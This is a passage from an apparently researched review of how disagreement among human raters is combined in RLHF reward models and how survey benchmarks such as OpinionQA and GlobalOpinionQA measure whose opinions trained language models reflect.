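The researchers mostly attributed inconsistent ratings of answers about values to preferences formed on the spot. One participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The participant may have found the answer balanced the first time and evasive the second. In that case, the change would reflect an unstable moral judgement but not necessarily inattention.

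The PluriHarms raters also scored three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 17 percent of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. These differences could come from sensitivity to wording as well as carelessness, and three pairs are too few to estimate how common either is in moral judgements generally.

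Raters can disagree much less when they score the same texts a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts twice for subjectivity. Their second-round scores correlated with each other at 0.68, higher than the correlation between either person's first and second scores. Some convergence was to be expected, because the sample included texts on which they had originally disagreed strongly.

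These studies cannot show how much moral disagreement comes from inattention, but inattention probably does not create most of the differences between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. If careless raters are spread across all groups, they mainly make group differences look smaller.

Removing every rater who disagrees with the majority could discard minority views along with errors. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a statistical method that uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while preserving systematic disagreements between groups. The method recovered the correct labels better than traditional ways of combining ratings.

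### Values and beliefs as predictors

Beliefs sometimes predict ratings better than demographic categories do. In Sap and colleagues' study of 15 posts, racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with how offensive raters found anti-Black posts, while Black and white raters differed only slightly. Squaring the correlation gives 26 percent of the variance explained, compared with 4.5 percent in Hu and Collier's analysis of the same paper's larger set of posts. But the 26 percent applies to each rater's average over five similar posts, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

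*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found a weaker version of this pattern in labels of posts about US elections. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters' political ideology had an association of 0.27 with whether they labelled a post as speculation. Education and area of residence had associations of at most about 0.15 with any label.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes raters by their values instead of their demographics. A language model read some of a person's earlier ratings and wrote a short description of the values they seemed to reflect. A second model used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. The profiles were more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that had both profiles and demographics, including DICES and PRISM, although the PRISM results were noisy.

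Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups with similar profiles. In DICES, two such groups captured 60 percent of the useful information in raters' earlier ratings. So shared outlooks can explain much of the disagreement even when demographic groups don't.

The comparison favours value profiles, however, because they come from the person's own ratings on the same task. A profile may list caution as one of someone's values because they often answered "unsafe". To show that values predict ratings, researchers need to measure the values separately from the ratings.

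Li and colleagues gave PluriHarms participants questionnaires about values, moral concerns and empathy, but these measures and demographics together explained only the 2.3 percent reported above. Past ratings were more useful. Given 100 of a person's ratings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an error of about 20 points out of 100. With the group's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points.

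Sorensen and colleagues found that demographic information was at least as useful as value profiles only on OpinionQA, a collection of Americans' answers to opinion surveys. This was mainly because the demographic information included political affiliation. Hu and Collier found an even stronger relationship for voting in the 2012 US presidential election, where demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72 percent of the variance.

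A question about whether assisted dying should be legal is more like these survey questions than like a toxicity label. Raters' politics may therefore matter more for explicit moral questions than the toxicity studies suggest, but developers have published almost nothing about their raters' politics.

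## How divided ratings become one reward score

When raters disagree about an answer, the reward model still gives it a single score, so training has to combine their judgements. Developers seldom choose how, and *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) points out that nobody writes the rule down, because fitting the reward model to the ratings already combines them. For two answers to one prompt, a little algebra gives the result, which depends directly on which raters are in the pool.

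### One pair of answers

Suppose many raters compare answer A, which supports legal assisted dying, with answer B, which opposes it. Let p be the share of their choices that go to A, and let d be the score gap, r(A) − r(B). The reward model predicts a choice of A with probability sigmoid(d), so its average loss is:

loss = −p · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) · log(1 − sigmoid(d))

The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the actual share, so that sigmoid(d) = p. Solving for d gives the log-odds of p:

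d = log(p / (1 − p))

Now suppose group 1 supplies a share w of the ratings and picks A at rate p₁, while group 2 supplies the rest and picks A at rate p₂. Then:

p = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weighted average for any number of groups. Each group's weight is its share of the ratings rather than its share of the raters, which matters when a few raters produce most of the ratings, as a few of Anthropic's did.

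If group 1 prefers A to B 70 percent of the time and group 2 prefers it 20 percent of the time, A wins 60 percent of comparisons in a pool that is 80 percent group 1. A's score is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405, higher than B's. In an evenly mixed pool, A wins 45 percent of comparisons, and its score is 0.201 lower than B's. Changing the mix of raters changes which response scores higher, even when each group's preferences stay the same.

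A gap of 0.405 could also come from a pool in which everyone leans slightly towards A, or from one in which 60 percent always choose A and 40 percent always choose B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal such hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. OpenAI's raters ranked at least four answers at a time for InstructGPT. But developers often break rankings into separate pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and the pairs no longer show which choices came from the same person.

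### How beta sharpens a majority

Reinforcement learning then looks for the language model with the highest average score after the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best model would be:

π(y) = π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z and leaves:

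odds of A = starting odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, so its odds are 1, and β is 0.1. With the 80/20 pool, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98 percent of the time. With the 50/50 pool, it gives A about 12 percent of the time.

| β | 80/20 pool, where 60% of choices favour A | 50/50 pool, where 45% favour A |
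|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 47% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 12% |

A model that always gives A earns a higher average score than one that gives A 60 percent of the time, because A has the higher score. Only the penalty stops the model from always giving A. When β is 1 and the starting model gives A and B equally often, the penalty happens to be just strong enough to reproduce the raters' split. A smaller β weakens the penalty and shifts the model toward the majority's answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, even a 51 to 49 split leads to a model that always gives the majority's answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves more generally that as the penalty shrinks, the model concentrates on the top-scoring answer, which disadvantages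 anyone who would have ranked another answer first.

As with majority votes, the make-up of the rater pool matters most when opinion is almost evenly split. In the example, A and B tie when group 1 supplies 60 percent of the ratings. Near that point, with β at 0.1, each extra percentage point of ratings from group 1 raises the trained model's use of A by about five percentage points.

Real training stops short of this optimum because developers end it after a limited number of steps and a language model cannot change the probability of one answer without affecting many others. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early weakens the sharpening but does not remove it, because training still moves toward the same optimum. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since only the ratio r/β enters the formula. If a reward model has overfitted and exaggerates the gaps between scores,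 a larger β can partly correct for this. The figures in the table are therefore limits. Amplification means that a model favours a group's opinions by more than the group's share of the data, and experiments are needed to measure how much of it occurs in practice.

DPO skips the reward model but has the same optimum as training with one, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that it has the same problem of combining raters' preferences.

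### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for a model that virtually ignores minority preferences. A small β can cause it, but their main concern is the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives B 99 percent of the time and A 1 percent, β is 1, 60 percent of raters prefer A, and the reward model represents that split perfectly. Training raises the odds of A from 1/99 to 1.5/99, so the model still gives A only about 1.5 percent of the time, even though most raters prefer it.

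With β at 0.1, the same model would give A about 37 percent of the time. Lowering β weakens the starting model's influence but exaggerates the raters' majority. No single value of β will generally make the trained model match the raters on every question, because how far the starting model leans varies by question.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real models are by generating pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Usually one answer was vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of each word or word fragment, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer.

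This makes the experiment weaker evidence about opinions than about exact wordings. A chatbot can support assisted dying in thousands of different sentences, each extremely improbable. Its position depends on the total probability of those sentences, which can be moderate even when any two answers differ enormously in probability. Xiao and colleagues suggest that collapse may explain why models put nearly all their probability on one survey answer, but their experiment did not test survey questions.

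They also replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety and, in theory, makes the model match the reward model's preferences. A version adapted to natural language reduced the mismatch on Llama-2-7B from 2.23 to 1.57 by their measure. The answers became somewhat less fluent and more than doubled in length.

### Three or more answers

The formula for a pair does not cover cases where raters compare several answers to one prompt. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but is not in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count if it can give every answer its own score and raters compare all pairs equally often.

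The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule associated with Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below that candidate. The equivalent score for a chatbot's answer is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Answer C describes both sides of the assisted dying debate without taking a position. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank the answers A, C, B and the other 40 percent rank them C, B, A.

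| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in favour | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, against | 40% | – | 0% | 20% |
| C, both sides | 40% | 100% | – | 70% |

C gets the highest score, although most raters put A first. A would overtake C only if its supporters made up more than two thirds of the pool. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability over strong support. Critics of the Borda rule say this preference favours bland answers. In this way, a divided pool could produce an even-handed chatbot without instructions to be neutral, although developers also write such instructions.

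The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. If the model that generated the answers had written C in four wordings, and raters chose between those wordings at random, each version of C would win 58 percent of its comparisons. A would still win 60 percent and would now come first. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward models have this weakness, and a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. The remedy requires a measure of similarity, so someone has to decide when two answers count as the same.

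Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If A's supporters pretended to like C least, C's count would fall to 40 percent and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which is well known from elections. Paid raters may have little reason to misreport, but activists who rate answers as ordinary users might.

### Strength of preference

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users' choices. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which saves most users a little time but leaves a few students without information they need to afford college.

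Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, whether or not it uses the Borda rule, can always rank answers by their average value to people if it sees only comparisons. They also find that the standard method usually gets the order right if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. That condition is plausible for differences in taste about style, but less so for a question on which one group has much more at stake.

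Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose the answer they prefer more reliably when the difference in satisfaction is large. A number k sets this reliability, so that at k = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99 percent of the time.

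Suppose 20 percent of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 80 percent value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks A. The second group only slightly prefers B and picks A 38 percent of the time. Each option gets about half the votes, although average satisfaction would be 0.20 with A and 0.08 with B.

Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve to the average satisfaction the trained model achieves. With many possible answers and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly k/2, which is 2.5 at k = 5. RLHF without a penalty has a worse guarantee, but its distortion at k = 5 is at most about 6.4. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with k. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers the starting model rarely gives, because the reward model then fits those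 comparisons well and may misorder the answers the penalty still allows the language model to use.

Gölz and colleagues show that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. Instead of using scores, it trains a model whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model that is equally close to the starting model. This protects average satisfaction better in the worst case but does not specifically protect minorities. In the example with three answers, A wins 60 percent of comparisons against B and 60 percent against C, so Nash learning without a penalty would always give A. The bounds come from populations that the researchers constructed for their proofs, so they do not show how much satisfaction would be lost with a typical rater pool.

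### Many prompts with one rater each

Preference datasets often have only one rater per pair. Suppose 1,000 users ask about assisted dying in different words, and a single rater from the 80/20 pool judges each pair of answers. About 600 raters choose the supportive answer and 400 the opposing one. A reward model that treats the questions as equivalent learns the 60/40 split, but one that memorizes each question can learn a large score gap for each one, as if every choice had been unanimous. How much disagreement the reward scores reflect therefore depends on how the model generalizes as well as on the votes.

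When raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, the wording may also hint at who they are. A reward model could learn to favour B when a question mentions God and A when it mentions autonomy. It would then preserve some of the disagreement by favouring answers that agree with the person asking, and the pool's overall majority would matter less.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested how well a reward model trained mostly on single judgements predicts divided opinion. Three people estimated, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several acceptable ones. The researchers then had Llama 3 judge each training pair ten times and trained the reward model to separate the two answers' scores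 more widely when those judgements agreed. This raised the correlation for prompts with several acceptable answers to 0.63. The test relied on guesses about other people's preferences, so it can't show how accurate the reward model was for any real population.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the lower-ranked answer. The model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so fitting many other comparisons can push this pair into the wrong order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that giving some comparisons more weight can prevent this.

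### Majority votes, averages and separate ratings

Developers who do collect several ratings per pair can combine them before training. Suppose there are many similar pairs, that five raters judge each one, and that each rater independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing A. The rule for combining the ratings changes the score gap:

| Rule | Share of training labels for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
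| Keep every rating | 60% | 0.41 |
| Average the five ratings | 60% | 0.41 |
| Keep one rating at random | 60% | 0.41 |
| Take the majority vote | 68% | 0.77 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 88% | 2.03 |

Keeping every rating and averaging the ratings give the same result here, because the loss depends only on the share of choices for A. The two methods differ when the number of raters varies, since keeping every rating gives more weight to pairs with more raters. Keeping one random rating per pair preserves the split but discards four fifths of the data. Majority voting exaggerates the split before β has any effect. Requiring unanimity exaggerates it further and removes about 91 percent of the pairs, including most of those on which people disagree.

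With more than two answers, majority voting also changes which one wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that it replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. On assisted dying, A would win both of its contests and C only one, so A would get the top score instead of C, the even-handed answer.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained seven models with DPO to compare ways of handling divided ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, with about three raters per answer. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the models' output the most, by 0.242 on their measure, followed by averaging the ratings (0.229), taking the majority vote (0.158), using one rating per answer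 (0.146) and using only unanimous ratings (0.039).

Some of these differences may come from the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, so keeping every rating could provide about three times as many training examples. Raters agreed completely on only about 15 percent of answers. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that preserving the degree of disagreement helps in itself. The outcome was toxicity as scored by another language model, and a less toxic model does not necessarily represent its raters' moral views more faithfully.

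All of these rules take the raters' choices as given, but the question format can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), participants could mark more than one answer as acceptable, and doing so was the most common pattern across 321 sets of judgements. Picking only the majority's winner discarded other answers that most participants had also accepted. Raters who must choose between A and C may look divided even if nearly all of them would accept C.

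### The limits of a single reward

A single reward score can't match the scores that two groups with opposite preferences would each have produced alone. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result and prove a lower bound on the mismatch. For a group with sufficiently distinctive preferences, the bound rises as those preferences become more distinctive and falls as the group's share of the ratings grows. The result doesn't rule out a compromise that both groups find tolerable.

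Their experiments used artificial raters. In one, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences, and the researchers trained a reward model on mixtures of their choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices 70 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose from 67 to 72 percent. Real groups may agree more often than these simulated ones, which were instructed to have different preferences.

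Chakraborty and colleagues propose training a separate reward model for each cluster of similar raters, then repeatedly adjusting the language model in favour of whichever cluster it currently serves worst. By the smaller group's standards, this model's answers were better than the original model's 60 percent of the time in a test on 50 prompts, compared with 45 percent for a model trained with a single reward on the ten-to-one mixture. The method finds the clusters from the ratings, so it requires a record of which ratings came from the same person, but not that person's age or religion.

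*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a related method that learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each rater their own weights on them. The reward model can then score an answer separately for each rater. A developer who wants one chatbot for everyone still has to decide how to combine those scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the content of the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, 77 percent when it covered only harmlessness, and 53 percent when it covered both. The drop revealed a conflict between the two sets of rating instructions that an ordinary reward model would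 have averaged away. The researchers did not test whether the method also detects disagreements between groups of raters.

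## Whose opinions trained models express

Developers rarely publish their reward models, so most researchers study the opinions of finished language models. They give a model questions from a public opinion survey and measure its opinion alignment, which is how closely its answers match those of a particular group. If raters pass on their own views, a model should resemble the kinds of people who rated responses for its training, though a close match doesn't show where its opinions came from.

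### How OpinionQA measures alignment

The best-known test of this kind is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It consists of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to family life, taken from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Pew recorded who gave which answer, so the researchers could calculate how each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or widowed people, answered.

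They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model would continue with "A", "B" and so on, rather than having it write an answer. They left out the option to refuse and scaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A model's answer to a question is therefore a distribution over the options, like a group's.

To compare two distributions, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each distribution as piles of sand on a row of answer options. The distance is the least work it takes to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving all the sand by one option counts as 1. Alignment is then:

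alignment = average over all questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, and N − 1 is the largest possible distance, so alignment runs from 0 to 1. The order of the options matters, so if everyone in a group answers "definitely yes", a model that answers "probably yes" scores higher than one that answers "definitely no".

Suppose a survey has a question on whether the law should allow assisted dying, with the options "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "definitely no". In group 1, the shares choosing each option are 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. A model puts all its probability on "probably yes". Matching the group means moving 0.3 of that probability one step to "definitely yes", 0.2 one step to "probably no", and 0.2 two steps to "definitely no". The distance is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the alignment is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.70. The table adds a second, more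 opposed group and a model that spreads its probability evenly.

| Model's answers | Group 1 (30, 30, 20, 20) | Group 2 (10, 20, 30, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| All on "probably yes" | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 25 percent on each option | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The model that takes no position scores higher with both groups than the model that takes one, because members of real groups disagree and the measure gives higher scores to spread-out answers. It also comes closest to whichever group is most evenly split. A model can therefore score high on alignment either by matching a group's opinions or by spreading its answers evenly across the options.

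### From base models to tuned models

None of the nine models matched the American public's opinions well. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model tuned on human feedback, matched the public less closely than davinci, a base model from 2020.

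The base models came closest to political moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberals, people with high incomes and a good education, and people with no religion or one other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. Every model matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

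Santurkar and colleagues repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order, and the results held. But these checks do not rule out an effect of spread in the answers. If moderates are more evenly divided than liberals and conservatives on most questions, a base model that spreads its probability across the answer letters would resemble moderates without sharing their opinions.

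Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, a much sharper split than in any real group. To test whether it had collapsed onto the most common opinion of some group, the researchers also compared it with artificially sharpened versions of the human answers. Its answers were close to the majority views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 percent, which no group of actual Democrats would do. Training with a weak penalty would be expected to produce such a collapse, but the experiment did not test the cause.

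The liberal lean had exceptions, such as religion, where text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives. Only 12 of the questions concern religion, so this finding is less certain than the overall pattern.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's opinions, and models still matched some groups better than others. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) studied newer models using Pew data from 2019. When tuned models simulated different groups, they made the differences between the groups about twice as large as they are among people. Base models shrank the differences to about 70 percent of their real size.

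The OpinionQA study is still the usual evidence for the claim that human feedback makes chatbots liberal, but it tested models from early 2023 or earlier, which their developers have since withdrawn.

### Comparing the opinions with InstructGPT's raters

Santurkar and colleagues remark that the groups closest in opinion to OpenAI's tuned models "line up" with the raters in the InstructGPT survey. They do match on education, since most of those raters were graduates.

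The base models matched people 65 and older poorly before any rater could have influenced them, possibly because the web text used in pretraining contains less writing by older people. The tuned models also matched that age group poorly, and none of those raters was 65 or older, but the lack of older raters may not be the cause.

Income is harder to reconcile with the raters' demographics, because the highest bracket in Pew's polls starts at $100,000 a year and few contractors in Manila or Dhaka are likely to earn that much.

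The raters cannot be compared with the models on politics or religion, because OpenAI did not ask them about either. The Filipino and Bangladeshi raters come from largely religious countries, so they are not an obvious match for models whose answers resemble those of Americans without a religion. OpinionQA cannot show whether the models' answers also resemble those of Filipinos or Bangladeshis, because all its respondents live in the United States.

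The researchers decline to infer who the raters were from the models' opinions. They note in a footnote that OpenAI had not disclosed the data or raters it used for its commercial models, and that these may have differed from those in the InstructGPT paper.

Their list of models gives further reasons for doubt. It describes text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations. If that is correct, no reward model contributed to the shift in those two. Text-davinci-002 was also built on a different base model, code-davinci-002, so comparing it with davinci mixes the effects of tuning and pretraining. AI21's tuned model gave answers much like those of the base models, so tuning on human feedback evidently doesn't always produce a liberal shift.

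### Opinions across countries

OpinionQA cannot show whether a model resembles Americans more than other people. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) addressed this in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of people's beliefs. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions option by option, regardless of the options' order.

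When Anthropic researchers tested one of the company's models, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. The model was also far more certain than any population. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of about 1 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

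When a prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model's answers moved towards Russian opinion but sometimes overshot it. About 31 percent of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave this option a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 74 percent when it answered as a Russian. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers closest to those of people who speak that language.

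Durmus and colleagues suggest that the Western lean probably comes from English training data and English human feedback. Their raters were mainly North Americans, whose demographics they say roughly matched the US census. But they also report in a footnote that, to their surprise, varying the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This weakens the case for feedback, because if American raters had moved the model towards American opinion, more training on their preferences should have moved it further.

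Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did find a change during tuning. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, they compared four open chat models with their base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven countries studied had answered. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more similar each model's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries. A negative number means the answers were closer to opinion in the other country.

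| Compared with | Llama 2, base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models changed in similar ways. All of them started out closer to Nigerian than to American opinion and ended up closer to American opinion. The gap between their similarity to American opinion and their similarity to German, Australian or Brazilian opinion hardly changed. A gap of a few points is small, and it could widen because a model moves towards American opinion or away from the other country's.

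Human raters cannot be the direct cause in most of these cases, because only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. The other three models learned from GPT-4's comparisons of answers. The people whose ratings helped train GPT-4 may have had an indirect influence, but so may GPT-4's pretraining and instructions. The models also differed in their supervised fine-tuning data, most of which was in English. Meta had not released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, from before it was trained on human ratings, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effect of those ratings from that of the demonstrations.

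### Moral dilemmas in 107 languages

Surveys mix moral questions with others, such as how much people worry about debt. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a more purely moral test, MultiTP. It builds on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world gave about 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers wrote 460 such dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and put them to 19 models.

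Six percentages summarize a model's preferences. They are the shares of dilemmas in which it spares humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over those of low status. Misalignment is the straight-line distance between the model's six numbers and those of a country's population:

misalignment = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

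Each m is one of the model's shares and each h is the corresponding human share, both written as numbers from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and the maximum is √6, or about 2.45. A model whose shares all differed from the human shares by 24.5 percentage points would score 0.6. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 series, scored below 0.6.

GPT-4o Mini had the worst score, mainly because it tended to give all-or-nothing answers, such as sparing humans over pets every time. This may be partly an artefact of the method. The researchers set the models to always give their most probable answer, so a model with a 60 percent chance of sparing the human in every dilemma would be recorded as doing so 100 percent of the time. A human percentage, in contrast, combines the choices of many people who disagree.

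Most models answered differently in different languages, but not in a way that favoured English. In Llama 3.1 70B, the best-matched model, misalignment was 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. For most models, misalignment did not correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers. These results are not what one would expect if English-speaking raters had instilled their own moral preferences, though dilemmas about runaway cars are presumably rare in preference data. Mapping languages to countries is also imprecise, since one set of English answers stands for both Britain and the United States.

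Developers can shift these preferences without new training. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on dilemmas from 20 countries. Adding a paragraph about a country's values to the prompt barely changed the answers. Their method combines the model's answers under four prompts, each describing a typical member of an age group or of the country as a whole. It lowered misalignment by 10 to 24 percent for six of the seven models.

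### The opinions of reward models

If raters influence a language model through RLHF, their opinions should appear in the reward model first. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) looked for them in seven open reward models. A reward model doesn't answer questions, so Yang had each one score every answer option for 493 OpinionQA questions. Yang then used a softmax to turn each question's scores into a distribution over the options and compared it with the survey groups' distributions.

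The reward models' opinions were closest to those of people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while those with very strong political views ranked low. The groups ranked similarly across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The ranking was most stable for income (0.91) and least stable for US citizenship (0.05).

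This is nearly the opposite of what the rater surveys would suggest, since most known rater pools consist largely of graduates. It resembles the pattern for base models in OpinionQA, and the explanation may be the same. If a reward model gives four options scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the resulting probabilities are nearly even, at 29, 26, 24 and 21 percent. A reward model with such similar scores would come closest to the groups whose opinions are most divided. Yang also found that the choice of reward model affected alignment much more than the choice of group, which could partly reflect how far apart each model's scores are.

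Even a clear opinion in the reward model may not reach the language model. Ryan and colleagues examined Starling, one of Yang's seven reward models. They took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its overall ranking of countries correlated with Americans' views in Gallup polls at 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023.

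The language model trained with this reward model did not adopt its ranking of countries. The language model's ranking still resembled that of its base model, Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suspect that the preference training included hardly any questions about countries, so the reward model had little effect on those answers. But they ranked countries for the language models by how probable each sentence was, and a sentence can be probable because a country's name is common. Models with the same pretraining would give higher probability to the same common names whatever their opinions, so the test may have missed some change.

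### Forced choices and free text

All the survey results above depend on making the model choose from a list, which ordinary users rarely do. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) challenged this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* Their example is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts that pressed the model to pick an answer.

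Without that pressure, all ten models in their own experiment often failed to choose an answer. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid one. Of the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Some models chose an answer when the prompt insisted on one, but the two versions of GPT-4 almost never did, even when the user claimed they would lose their job if the model refused.

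The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write a blog post or an opinion piece that took a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement changed in the other direction. This suggests that the list of options raised agreement whatever the politics of the statement. It still affected the political result, because about two thirds of the changes on economic questions were from left to right.

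Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the model's answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 statements. Its position on the test's map moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump but stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, so its general direction was more reliable than its exact position.

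Defenders of the test rely on this stability. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed choices leave out much of an opinion, but cites evidence that models lean the same way on a range of questionnaires. This evidence answers the worry that the Political Compass is an unusual test, but it is a weaker reply to Röttger and colleagues, because questionnaires that all use fixed choices could share the same distortion.

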